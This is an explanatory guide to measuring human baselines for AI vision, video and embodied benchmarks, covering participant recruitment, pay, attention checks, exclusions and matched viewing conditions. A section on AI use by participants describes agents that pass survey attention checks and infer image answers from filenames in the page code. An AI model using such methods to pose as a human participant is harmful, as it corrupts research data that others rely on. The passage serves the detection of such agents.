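The best-known expert score in computer vision shows how much preparation can matter. In the ImageNet test, a person or model picks five of 1,000 categories for a photograph and makes an error if the correct one is not among them. The categories include more than 100 breeds of dog. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) reported human results from two people.

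| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Human error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

GoogLeNet, the leading model of 2014, did worse than the first annotator and better than the second. The two annotators differed in both practice and ability, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in their results. But the first annotator's mistakes suggest that practice was important. About a quarter of them occurred because the annotator had not realised that the correct category was on the list, and over a third involved telling similar categories apart, such as breeds of dog. Most people who make these mistakes can see the photograph clearly but don't know the labels well enough.

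The 5.1% nevertheless became the human error rate for ImageNet. He and colleagues later reported a model with an error of 4.94% in a paper subtitled *Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*. The model's error rate was less than 0.2 percentage points below that of one well-practised person and 7 points below that of the second annotator. Nobody had measured how an unprepared member of the public would do.

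*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) reached a different conclusion about when models caught up. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people and first reviewed the labels, since many photographs show more than one object and the original key accepts only one. When every correct label was accepted, only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people. On the 590 object categories, which exclude animals and plants, people were still about 4 points more accurate than the best model, though today's models are far stronger. The early announcement had relied on one person's score and on an answer key under which some correct answers counted as wrong. The two dates for "human level" are five years apart largely because of how researchers measured people and checked the labels.

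### Choosing a group for the claim

The right group to recruit depends on whose performance the baseline is meant to estimate. Crowd workers are unsuitable for estimating how a radiologist would do, but so are experts for estimating how a typical adult would do, even though they are more qualified.

| Claim | Whom to test |
|---|---|
| People can solve these items | At least two people per item from outside the team, with experts for specialist items |
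| Online participants score this much | Crowd workers |
| A typical adult scores this much | Lay people chosen to match the adult population |
| Trained specialists score this much | Several outside experts whose training fits the items, with time to prepare |
| The items need expertise | Lay people and experts on the same items |

Lay people are the right choice for most tests of everyday perception and spatial reasoning, and a trial like the one on SSI-Bench can confirm that they are not at a disadvantage. For medicine, university science or coaching, developers should report an expert score and, if they can afford it, a lay score too. Readers can then see whether a model that scores below the experts still scores above people without training.

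When the budget for experts is small, it is better to have several experts answer the same sample of items than to have one expert answer every item. A budget for 300 answers could pay for one expert to answer 300 items or for five experts to answer the same 60. One expert would cover more of the benchmark, but only the five would show how much experts disagree, and on which items.

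## Getting real effort and keeping AI out of the human answers

Participants who rush, tire or misread the task score lower than they could. When participants give the questions to an AI model, their scores partly reflect the model's ability. Benchmark developers can limit both problems through pay, instructions and checks, but a measure that reduces one can make the other worse.

*Reward Enhances Online Participants' Engagement With a Demanding Auditory Task* (Bianco, Mills and colleagues, 2021) gives an idea of how much effort matters. Young adults had to pick out a colour and a number spoken over background voices. At a demanding level of noise, 47% could do this in the laboratory, compared with 12% of people recruited through Prolific. In a second experiment, 200 online participants received £2 for about 15 minutes, and half of them could also earn up to £5 for a good result. At a similar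 noise level, 47% of the bonus group succeeded, compared with 21% of the others. Poor headphones or noisy homes therefore explain little of the online shortfall. These percentages make the effect look large because they come from the noise levels at which the groups differed most. The bonus group's average threshold was only 1 decibel better.

Misread instructions can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*, online participants learned rules for sorting simple shapes into two groups. On the harder rules, their error rate levelled off near 20%, whereas laboratory participants had mostly got below 10%. Some of the online participants thought the rule kept changing. In a later version, participants had to answer questions about the instructions correctly before they could start, and the results came closer to the laboratory's.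 The researchers had also replaced the shapes, so the quiz may not explain all of the improvement, though their pilot data suggested that the shapes mattered little.

People, unlike models, also get tired. For this reason, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, limited the number of trials per person, and they recommend showing items in random order. Developers can then compare accuracy early and late in the session, and a drop is a sign of fatigue rather than harder items.

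### What each way of paying encourages

If a task pays 20 cents per answer, a careful participant who spends a minute on each question earns $12 an hour, while someone who clicks at random every ten seconds earns $72. Paying only for correct answers reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. At 25 cents per correct answer on four-option questions, the careful participant earns $13.50 an hour with 90% accuracy, while the random clicker still earns $22.50.

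| Payment | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay for a session | Finishing the session | Careless work earns as much as careful work |
| Pay per answer | Speed | Guessing pays best |
| Pay per correct answer | Accuracy, if guessing is hard | People skip hard items, as on ARC-AGI-2, or guess quickly |
| Flat pay plus an accuracy bonus | Effort throughout the session | A small bonus does little, and AI help becomes more profitable |

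In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) tested several of these schemes on 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid 50 cents to look for 20 misspellings planted in an article. Some could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers had found, and they found 1.3 more on average than workers without a bonus. Workers who received the extra $1 unconditionally also found 1.3 more. Guaranteeing the 50 cents to anyone who found at least one error lowered the average by 1.5. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers on ordinary flat pay already try fairly hard because they fear that the researcher will reject poor work.

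Bonuses helped only on tasks where people who spent longer also did better. A pilot can show whether a benchmark has this pattern. Extra time probably helps people follow a line through a tangle, but it may not help them recognise a familiar object.

The evidence on whether higher pay improves accuracy is mixed. In the shape-sorting experiments, raising pay from $0.75 to $2 plus a bonus of up to $2.50 cut the dropout rate from about 25% to 11% but made no clear difference to accuracy. That comparison had only about 20 people per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* found in a Prolific experiment that higher pay was associated with fewer dropouts and better accuracy.

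A sensible default is to pay a fair hourly rate for a fixed set of items, plus a bonus large enough to notice. Cowley and colleagues set their rate, about $15 an hour, by timing pilot participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological AI evaluations, asks developers to state what incentives participants had.

### Attention checks and exclusions

Developers first check participants before the test, using a few practice items and a short quiz on the instructions. They then plant easy questions with known answers among the real ones. In Cowley and colleagues' study, these and other attention checks made up 10% of the trials. The planted questions have to be easy, since a hard one would measure ability instead of attention, and they should not count towards the score.

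One planted question is not enough, because someone clicking at random among four options has a 25% chance of passing it. If participants must get at least three of four such questions right, a random clicker passes only 5% of the time. An attentive person who gets each one right 95% of the time passes about 99% of the time.

Developers can also set a minimum response time, based on how quickly careful people answered in the pilot. For a video question, the minimum should be at least as long as the clip takes to reach the relevant event. After the test, developers can ask participants whether they used outside help and promise that the answer will not affect payment.

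Researchers need to set the rules for excluding people before anyone sees the scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating in advance which violations lead to exclusion, having blinded reviewers apply the rules, and keeping a timestamped log of decisions. For a human baseline, a blinded reviewer would see the planted questions and response times but not the person's score.

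Suppose ten people score 96, 92, 88, 84, 80, 76, 72, 68, 60 and 24% on a test with four options per item. The last one clicked at random and failed the planted questions. Removing this person raises the average from 74% to 79.6%, which is a better estimate. If the developers then decide that anyone below 70% can't have been trying, they also remove the people who scored 68% and 60%, and the baseline rises to 84%. A model that scored 82% would then be 2 points below the human baseline instead of 2.4 points above it.

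Removing low scorers inflates the baseline even when everyone is equally able. If each person has a 70% chance of answering each of 20 items correctly, some will score below 60% through bad luck. Removing them raises the expected average from 70% to about 72%.

For MERA Multi, Chervyakov and colleagues gave annotators control tasks during the work and afterwards removed those who kept making errors and whose answers did not match the majority's. This filter is reasonable where nearly everyone agrees, but on RealVQA, an image dataset, annotators agreed only 70% of the time, so it may have removed honest people who found the questions hard. Reporting the score with and without exclusions would show how much the filter changes it.

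### How many participants use AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise a research abstract. It based the estimate on keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text. A follow-up on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used one.

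The follow-up tested countermeasures on another 720 people. With no countermeasures, estimated AI use was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use a model and showed the text as an image, which prevented copying. Asking people afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it. These numbers are now out of date. Showing the text as an image worked because few tools could read images at the time, and it offers little protection today for a benchmark made of images.

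Since then, the concern has widened from people who paste text into a chatbot to agents that complete the whole study. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of attention checks across 6,000 trials, including logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines.

The most direct evidence for image tasks comes from *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (Panda, Chona and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a web survey with a page of image questions and had three small open-weight language models attempt it a total of 600 times. The models could not see the pictures, but they passed the attention checks on both the text and image pages in every completed run. They worked out the image answers from filenames and descriptions in the page's code. When the researchers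 replaced these with neutral labels, the models' image answers fell towards chance. A small vision model that received screenshots still did well on the image attention check, but two others never finished the survey. Developers should therefore remove revealing filenames, but this will not stop a current model that can see the screen.

An agent's ability to pass the checks does not show how often agents take part. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that a person who asks a chatbot for help, an agent that someone sends to a survey link, and an agent with its own long-standing panel account are different problems. Estimates of how common agents are disagree widely:

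- *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. It flagged 11–16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere, and the flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned scripted bots than of language models.
- *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform. Among people tested in person, 2.4% failed.

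The low estimate relies on a detector built by Prolific, which funded the study. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five agents, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot test the tool. The high estimate may include careless people, who are probably more common online than under supervision. Neither estimate settles the rate, but both show that the choice of platform matters a lot.

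*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors could identify text written entirely by a model, but performed close to chance at identifying agents completing a survey. Combining clues from all of a respondent's answers raised the detection score for agents from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Multiple-choice answers about images provide even less to analyse, because they have no writing style.

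Unusual response times don't prove that a participant is a bot either. One research team suspected bots in its Prolific data because of them, but later accepted a critic's argument that this was not enough evidence. The same team's paper, *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, showed on video that bots created by prompting alone could complete three typical behavioural experiments.

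These prevalence estimates come from surveys and writing tasks, and are a poor guide to the rate on image and video items. A participant can photograph an image question or record a clip for a chatbot, but this takes more effort than pasting text, and the benefit depends on how well the model does the task.

### Which way AI answers move the baseline

If people score H, the model they use scores M, and a share c of the answers comes from the model, the measured baseline is

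(1 − c) × H + c × M.

When participants use the same model that the benchmark tests, the measured gap between people and the model shrinks, whichever scores higher. In the living-room example, people scored 92% and the model 61%. If a fifth of the human answers came from that model, the baseline would fall to 85.8%, and the gap would shrink from 31 points to 24.8. On a test where people score 40% and the model 80%, the same share would raise the baseline to 48% and shrink the model's lead from 40 points to 32.

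The gap can also grow if participants use a stronger model than the one being tested. Suppose people score 60% on their own, the tested model scores 50%, and the participants' chatbot scores 90%. If the chatbot supplies a fifth of the answers, the human baseline rises to 66% and the gap widens from 10 points to 16.

People may also ask a model for help only when they are stuck, and then even a model that is weaker than they are overall can raise their score. Someone who knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses the rest among four options will get about 70 right. If they instead ask a model that can solve half of the remaining 40, they will get 80.

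Scripted bots that answer at random lower any baseline that is above chance. If they made up 16% of the living-room participants, the score would fall from 92% to about 81%. Planted questions would screen out most of these bots, but not a capable AI agent.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it helps with | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised testing in person | AI use, distraction and false identities | Staff, a room and travel, and mostly local participants |
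| Screen recording | AI use on the same device | Consent, privacy and review time, and a phone beside the screen stays out of view |
| A trusted panel | Bots and fake accounts | A higher price, and a real member can still ask a chatbot |
| Asking people not to use AI | Casual use | Almost free, but relies on honesty |

Paying 20 participants $15 each for a one-hour session costs $300. Paying a reviewer $40 an hour to spend 15 minutes on each screen recording brings the total to $500. Testing the same people in person in groups of four, with one supervisor paid $40 an hour and $20 per participant for travel, would cost $900 before rent. Cowley and colleagues wanted the extra control of an in-person study but could not afford one.

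Trusted panels can cost less per usable session even when they charge more. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found that platforms with their own panels cost the least once poor answers were discounted. For example, if a session costs $8 but only half are usable, each usable one costs $16, compared with $13.33 on a panel that charges $12 and delivers 90%. The same study found that differences in the quality of human respondents across platform types mattered several times more than AI use. However, *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* documents irregularities even on Prolific, which has a good reputation.

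When supervising everyone is too expensive, developers can test a smaller group in person and compare its scores with those of similar people who take the same items online. If the supervised group averages 80% and the online group 70%, low effort online is a likely cause. An online average of 90% would suggest AI help. Similar averages are reassuring but not conclusive, because low effort lowers the online score, help from a strong model raises it, and the two effects can cancel out.

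## Giving people and models the same images and questions

Attentive participants who work without AI may still take a different test from the model. In the living-room example, people might watch the video once on a small screen and read each question afterwards, while the model has both the question and the frames as it answers. Cowley and colleagues advise matching the two evaluations as closely as possible, including the specific items that people and algorithms complete. An exact match is often impossible because a model has no screen or viewing distance, but developers can still record what people and models were each given.

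| Condition | For people | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | Seconds per image, or how often a video may play | Number of video frames |
| Question order | Question before or after the image, and whether the image stays visible during the answer | Whether the model processes the image together with the question |
| Image size and zoom | Displayed size, screen resolution, viewing distance, zoom | Input resolution, and any tool for cropping or enlarging |
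| Answer options | Number, wording and order | The same |
| Instructions | Text on the screen | Prompt |
| Practice | Practice items and feedback | Worked examples in the prompt |
| Outside tools | Web search, calculator, notes, specialist software | Web search, code, specialist software |

### Viewing time and question order

HumanVQA, from November 2026, measured how much viewing conditions change human scores on existing benchmarks. Kang and colleagues drew 96 items at random from each of ten image benchmarks, 960 in all. They reduced each item to two options, the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, so that chance was 50%.

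Each participant answered items under four conditions. The image stayed on screen either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for an eye movement, or until the participant chose to continue. The question appeared either only after the image or both before and after it. In all four conditions, a pattern of visual noise replaced the image before the participant answered.

The 153 participants completed 35,136 trials in total. Of these participants, 100 answered 240 items each online, 20 answered 240 items each in a laboratory, and 33 answered 192 items each online with the original answer options. To control the physical size of the images on home computers, online participants adjusted a rectangle on the screen until it matched a credit card. Kang and colleagues rotated the items so that different people saw each one under each condition, with four to nine online answers per item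 and condition.

The table shows the accuracy of the 100 online participants and how many of the 20 models scored higher on the same items.

| Condition | Image shown for | Question shown | Human accuracy | Models ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After | 66.9% | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before and after | 68.7% | 13 |
| Free viewing | No set limit | After | 75.8% | 7 |
| Guided search | No set limit | Before and after | 81.0% | 6 |

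Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points when people could take their time, but 1.8 points when they had only a glimpse of the image. The difference between a glimpse and guided search was 14 points overall, ranging from 6.7 points on SugarCrepe, where people choose between similar captions, to 24.4 points on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world photographs.

Seven models scored between the human scores in the top and bottom rows. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 72.4%, which is 5.5 points above people who glimpsed the images and 8.6 points below people who searched them with the question in mind. Both comparisons use the same items and group of participants.

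The seven models that beat people in some viewing conditions but not others are mostly small or old. The most accurate model, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people in every condition. Its lead was 26.6 points over people in the glimpse condition and 12.5 points over people in the guided search condition.

*EgoSchema* (2023) introduced a video benchmark of five-option multiple-choice questions about three-minute clips filmed from the camera wearer's point of view, and reported human accuracy in five settings.

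| Setting | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer in under one minute | 67.0% |
| Video at one frame per second | 67.2% |
| Answer in under three minutes | 68.0% |
| No constraint | 75.0% |
| Whole video first, then the question, no rewatching | 76.2% |

*HCQA @ Ego4D EgoSchema Challenge 2024* (2024) describes the winning entry in the 2024 EgoSchema competition, which scored 75%. That was 7 or 8 points above people in the three most restricted settings, level with people who had no constraint, and slightly below those who watched the video first. Most readers see only one of these human scores. For example, the survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) gives the human score as roughly 76% without mentioning the setting.

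On EgoSchema, people did slightly better when the question came after the video, but on HumanVQA they did better when it came first. The EgoSchema difference is too small to interpret. Four of the five scores are each based on five hours of video, or about 100 clips. With one question per clip, the margin of error for each score is roughly 9 points, so even the difference between 67% and 76% is uncertain.

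### Answer options

The number of answer options matters at least as much as the viewing condition. Kang and colleagues took 192 of their items from benchmarks that mostly offer more than two options. They tested the 33 additional participants on these items with the original two to five options. In guided search, human accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 73.6% for the main group, which had two options. Accuracy dropped by 16 to 21 points across the four conditions, much of it because random guesses succeed less often. The effect of viewing time and question order stayed about the same.

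Models lost points too, so the damage is limited if people and models get the same options, but much greater if they don't. The published accuracies on these 192 items show how many of the 20 models beat people in guided search under each combination.

| Options for people | Options for models | Models ahead of people |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Two | 8 |
| Original | Original | 6 |
| Original | Two | 13 |
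| Two | Original | 2 |

A developer who simplified the questions for people but not for models would find only two models ahead of people, while simplifying them only for models would put 13 ahead. Changing the format for both can also alter the comparison. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, was 8 points ahead of people when questions had two options and 6.5 points behind with the original options.

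Smaller changes in format may matter little. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which introduced the image benchmark MMVP, reports that GPT-4V scored 38.7% with the standard options, 40.3% with the options in reverse order, and 37.3% with numbered instead of lettered options. These differences are much smaller than the effect of adding options.

The required answer format can also hide what a model can do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that task demands unrelated to the ability being measured can mask a model's capabilities. In HumanVQA, several models responded to some prompts with full sentences instead of a single letter. Kang and colleagues excluded those prompts for the models concerned, because marking the sentences wrong would have tested format-following more than vision. People had an easier task, since they only had to press one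 of two keys.

### The V* score of 98.95%

Three of the ten benchmarks in HumanVQA came with a published human score. Only one of those scores was close to what Kang and colleagues measured, even in guided search.

| Benchmark | Published | Glimpse | Guided search | Published minus guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5% | 66.5% | 87.5% | 2 points |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 65.1% | 82.5% | 13 points |
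| V* | 98.95% | 48.0% | 60.6% | 38 points |

The MMVP mismatch is probably larger than it looks. The published score is the average score of four volunteers, with a pair of questions counted as correct only if both answers are right. If people's mistakes on the two questions were independent, 82.5% accuracy on single questions would mean about 68% on pairs.

The largest mismatch is on V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, such as the colour of a distant clock or whether a broom is to the left of a chair. Wu and Xie (2023) built it from 191 photographs averaging 2,246 by 1,582 pixels. They reported a human score of 98.95%, or 189 correct answers out of 191. In HumanVQA, people did no better than guessing on V* in three of the four conditions, and scored only 60.6% in the fourth, guided search.

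The choice of items cannot explain this. Kang and colleagues used 96 V* items, and the original score implies only two errors in total, so at least 94 of any 96 items were answered correctly. The answer format cannot explain it either, because HumanVQA offered two options where most of the original questions had four, which should have raised the score.

The most likely cause is the size of the images on the screen. HumanVQA showed them at 2.5, 4.2 or 6.7 inches wide, and participants could not zoom in. An object 40 pixels across in a photograph of average width would measure about 3 millimetres at the largest size and just over 1 millimetre at the smallest. Wu and Xie remark that people often zoom in when using their phones, but they do not say how many participants they had or how those participants viewed the photographs.

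Some good evidence supports this explanation. All 11 of the stronger models that read image and question together correctly answered 18 items that at most half of the people in guided search got right. Nine of those items came from V*. The answers were therefore visible in the image files, even though many people could not find them on the screen.

Across all ten benchmarks, using the largest images instead of the smallest raised accuracy by only 2.7 points. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with details that were too small at every size they tested. But it is also consistent with image size having little to do with the problem, and only a test with zoom can show which explanation is right.

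Two other features of the experiment probably contributed. Participants had to answer from memory, because the image had disappeared by the time they responded. When they controlled the viewing time themselves, they also looked for a median of only about two to three seconds. That is long enough for a simple picture, but probably too short to search a crowded street thoroughly.

Kang and colleagues do not fault the original studies, which may have been careful even though the papers do not describe the procedure. The 98.95% score was meant only to check that the questions could be solved, and it is the better evidence for that because it shows that someone could find nearly every answer. The 60.6% score estimates how well people do with a small image they cannot enlarge. If it were used as a general human baseline for V*, even Wu and Xie's own 2023 system, which scored 75.4%, would be well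 ahead of people.

### What the model can see

The way a model processes an image affects how much detail it can use. Some of the models in HumanVQA shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which would leave a 40-pixel object in an average V* photograph about 4 pixels wide. Others divide a large image into tiles and keep far more detail. When Kang and colleagues cut the image data available to Qwen2.5-7B from 1,280 units to 16, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. This drop is nearly as large as the difference in people's accuracy between guided search and a glimpse.

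Letting a model search an image can matter even more. Wu and Xie's system looks for the objects named in the question, crops the relevant regions and passes them to the language model. A version trained on the same data without this search scored 45.0% on V*, 30 points lower than the full system. Such a search tool works much like zoom, so comparing a model that has it with people who could not enlarge the image would be unfair to the people.

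For video, the nearest equivalent of human viewing time is the number of frames the model receives, though more frames do not always help. On EgoSchema, the 2023 model mPLUG-Owl scored 31.1% with five frames and 20.0%, the chance level, with 30. Developers therefore need to report the frame count beside the human viewing time, and should not assume that the model will score highest with the most frames.

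### The recommended protocol and its limits

Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard condition for comparing people with models. Of the four conditions, it is the closest to how researchers test models, and it gave the most consistent answers. In guided search, everyone who saw an item gave the same answer 45% of the time, compared with 22% after a glimpse.

They also recommend giving people and models the same items, answer options and scoring rule. If the answer depends on fine detail, developers should let people zoom in or view the image at full resolution, or label the human score as limited by the display. The report should include the viewing time, question order, image size and resolution, viewing distance, response format, number of participants per item and how often they agreed.

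This is a sensible default, but the study had no zoom condition, and it tested only English-speaking adults, using only multiple-choice questions. It collected four to nine answers per item in each condition, so its averages are more informative than its results for any single question.

Developers who adopt guided search should also consider changing it so that the image stays on the screen until the participant has answered. Most current models can use the image throughout their answer. A person who has to remember it may fail because of memory, which most benchmarks aren't meant to test.

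### Identical images can still favour one side

A comparison that gives people and models the same images can still be unfair if the researchers chose those images based on what one side can do. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) re-examined an experiment on how much of a photograph people need to recognise an object. The original researchers had cropped or blurred each image step by step until more than half of the participants failed.

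They then measured how sharply recognition dropped at that point. If 90% of people recognise the last usable crop and 20% recognise the next smaller one, the drop is 0.7. The drop averaged 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision algorithms on the same crops. The original researchers concluded that human vision relied on features the algorithms did not use.

The original study chose its crops at the point where people began to fail, and there was no reason for an algorithm to fail at the same point. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a neural network instead of people, so that the crops stopped where the network began to fail. The network's average drop in recognition on the original photographs was then 0.99, at least as sharp as the human drop. The apparent difference between people and machines disappeared when both went through the same procedure.

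Funke and colleagues' result shows that a machine can have the sharp drop that had seemed specific to people, although people and the network still needed different parts of the image. Their network was different from the algorithms in the original experiment, so the result does not show that those algorithms would have behaved the same way.

The same problem can arise whenever benchmark developers select items by testing only people or only models. Wu and Xie also published 17 V* questions that GPT-4V got wrong and their own system got right. Because the questions were selected this way, GPT-4V's poor result on them doesn't measure how often it fails on such questions in general. ARC-AGI-2 has a milder version of the problem on the human side, because the ARC Prize Foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. Developers who filter items this way should report the rule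 and, if possible, also compare people and models on an unfiltered sample.

### When matching is the wrong aim

Strictly matching the conditions for people and models can make a comparison fair but irrelevant. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray normally enlarges it and adjusts the contrast. A score from radiologists who saw each X-ray once, at a fixed size, would be weak evidence of whether a model could do their job. *FactoryBench* similarly let its expert use software, because nobody diagnoses a robot by reading thousands of sensor values unaided.

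*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises Firestone's proposal for making such comparisons fair, which is to limit machines like humans, limit humans like machines, and fit the task to whoever performs it. Reducing a model's image resolution limits the machine, and HumanVQA's glimpse condition limits people. Letting people zoom with a mouse while a model requests crops through software fits the task to each, although the procedures look quite different.

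An instruction alone does not limit a model the way a brief view limits a person, so developers who want to know what people see in a glimpse have to test people. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer under each of four viewing conditions, such as after seeing the image for 80 milliseconds. The instructions changed between 9% and 60% of the models' answers, but each model's accuracy varied by at most 3 points across the conditions, while human accuracy varied by 14 points.

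The right conditions depend on what the human score has to show.

| Question | Conditions for people | Conditions for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Can people find the answer in this image? | Full resolution, zoom, no time limit | None needed |
| Who gets more from the same view? | Question first, image visible throughout, no tools | The same level of detail, no tools |
| Who does the job better in practice? | The usual equipment, software and time | The usual harness and tools |
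| What do people take in at a glance? | Brief exposure followed by a mask | Standard input, reported as a reference only |

A comparison with normal tools needs more careful records than a strictly matched one, because the two sides can differ in more ways. Suppose people score 70% without zoom and 90% with it, and a model scores 80%. The model is 10 points ahead of people without zoom but 10 points behind people who have it. If developers can collect only one human score on a test of fine detail, they should allow zoom, log how often people use it and how long they take, and give the model full-resolution images and a way to enlarge them.

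## Testing people on embodied tasks

On embodied tasks, people have to act through the agent's controls as well as see the same images. Suppose the research group replaces its living-room video with a simulated room and asks participants to move a book from the shelf to the table. Nearly every adult would succeed in a real room, but in the simulator a participant might have to press a key for every step and every 30-degree turn, see the room only through a fixed forward-facing camera, and pick each action from a short list. If 80% succeed, that figure reflects the interface as well as the people, because some of those who failed may have misunderstood the room, but others may just have got stuck behind a sofa that was out of view.

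People tested in a real room would score close to 100%, but the developers would not learn whether anyone can do the task with the agent's camera and commands. The effect of the interface also depends on how familiar it is. Most adults click and drag every day, as the TuringSpace puzzles require, but many have never steered a camera through a house with a keyboard.

### Room-to-Room and ALFRED

Room-to-Room tests whether an agent can follow written directions through an unfamiliar building. Anderson, Wu and colleagues built it for *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) from panoramic photographs of 90 buildings, taken about 2.25 metres apart on average. The agent moves from one camera position to the next and succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal. The directions average 29 words. One example sends the agent upstairs, past a piano and along a hallway to moose antlers on the wall.

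For the human baseline, Mechanical Turk workers attempted 1,390 of the 4,173 test instructions. They saw the building in first person, moved by clicking on nearby camera positions, and earned a bonus for stopping within 3 metres of the goal. They succeeded 86.4% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the researchers' model and 13.2% for an agent that set off in a random direction.

If every person had stopped at the point on their route closest to the goal, the human score would have been 90.2%. So in about 4% of attempts people came within 3 metres of the goal but stopped farther away, and in about 10% they never came that close. Some of the instructions confused left and right, an error that better controls would not have fixed.

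People and the model could see the same views but had different controls. A worker could click on any reachable position in sight. The model could only turn left or right, look up or down, go forward or stop, and "forward" always led to the position nearest the centre of its view. Anderson and colleagues chose this simplification for their model, and the simulator did not require it. The difference in controls is unlikely to explain most of the 66-point gap, but the experiment cannot show how much it contributed, because no participants had to use the model's six actions.

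Two years later, *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) gave people and models the same actions. Its tasks are simulated household chores, such as heating a slice of potato and putting it on the counter, and a demonstration takes 50 steps on average. Five of the 13 actions are for moving and looking around, seven are for handling objects, and one is for stopping. An attempt ends early if it exceeds 1,000 steps or includes more than 10 failed actions, such as walking into a wall.

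Five participants did 20 tasks each, drawn at random from those set in rooms the models had not seen in training. They could get used to the simulator first, then worked with a keyboard and mouse under the same limits as the models. They completed 91 of the 100 tasks and scored 85.8% on a measure that also penalises extra steps. No model completed more than 0.5% of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms.

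The 91% success rate is good evidence for Shridhar and colleagues' conclusion that the written instructions match the tasks, but weaker evidence of how well people do household tasks in this simulator. With 100 attempts, the margin of error is about 6 points, and it would be larger if the five participants differed much in skill. Even someone who cooks every day could fail a task in the simulator by bumping into furniture too often.

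The human scores on both benchmarks are still useful, but the original model scores are far out of date. By 2019, Shridhar and colleagues were already describing progress on Room-to-Room as dramatic. SCOPER, a newer test of household tasks, gives a better idea of where models stand in 2026. The best model tested completed 42% of the tasks, and people completed 95%. SCOPER's tasks and controls differ from ALFRED's, so the 42% can't be used as a current ALFRED score, but it suggests that people still have a large lead on this kind of work.

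### Answering questions by looking around

In embodied question answering, an agent answers questions about a place, such as what colour the car beside the red one is. OpenEQA, a widely used benchmark for this task, has 1,636 questions about more than 180 indoor environments, according to *Spatiotemporal Knowledge Graphs as Persistent Scene Memory for Embodied Question Answering* (2025). A language model grades each answer from 1 to 5, and researchers convert the grades to a scale of 0 to 100.

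*BridgeEQA* (2025) describes two settings in OpenEQA. In one, the agent answers from recorded views that include everything it needs, and in the other it has to explore the building itself. Each setting needs its own human baseline. People who watch a recording don't have to find the right room, so their score is not a fair reference for an agent that must find it.

Ambiguous wording can also lower human scores. *Beyond the Destination* (2025) judged 62.3% of OpenEQA's questions to be ambiguous. If that is roughly right, a human score on OpenEQA partly measures how well people guess what the question writer meant. The estimate needs an independent check because it comes from the developers of a competing benchmark, who found only 9.7% of their own questions ambiguous. The same paper also lists scores in the exploring setting for two agents, both now old. An agent using GPT-4V scored 41.8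 on 184 questions, and the developers' own agent scored 43.3.

*CityEQA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested people on questions about a simulated city, with and without having to move through it. Each task starts within 200 metres of the object the question is about. Some participants had to find the object. They saw only the current camera image and had four commands: move forward by up to 10 metres, turn left by 30 degrees, turn right by 30 degrees, or stop and answer. Others received a single still image, taken from the position the question writer had used. A language model graded the answers to 200 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5.

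| | Given the still image | Had to find the view |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.87 | 4.94 |
| GPT-4o, or an agent using it | 4.37 | 3.00 |

Having to move did not lower people's scores. People who had to move scored 0.07 points higher than people with the still image, which is too small a difference to be reliable, but Zhao and colleagues describe a case where moving helped. Sunlight made a black car look grey in the still image, and a participant who could move looked at the car from the side and answered correctly.

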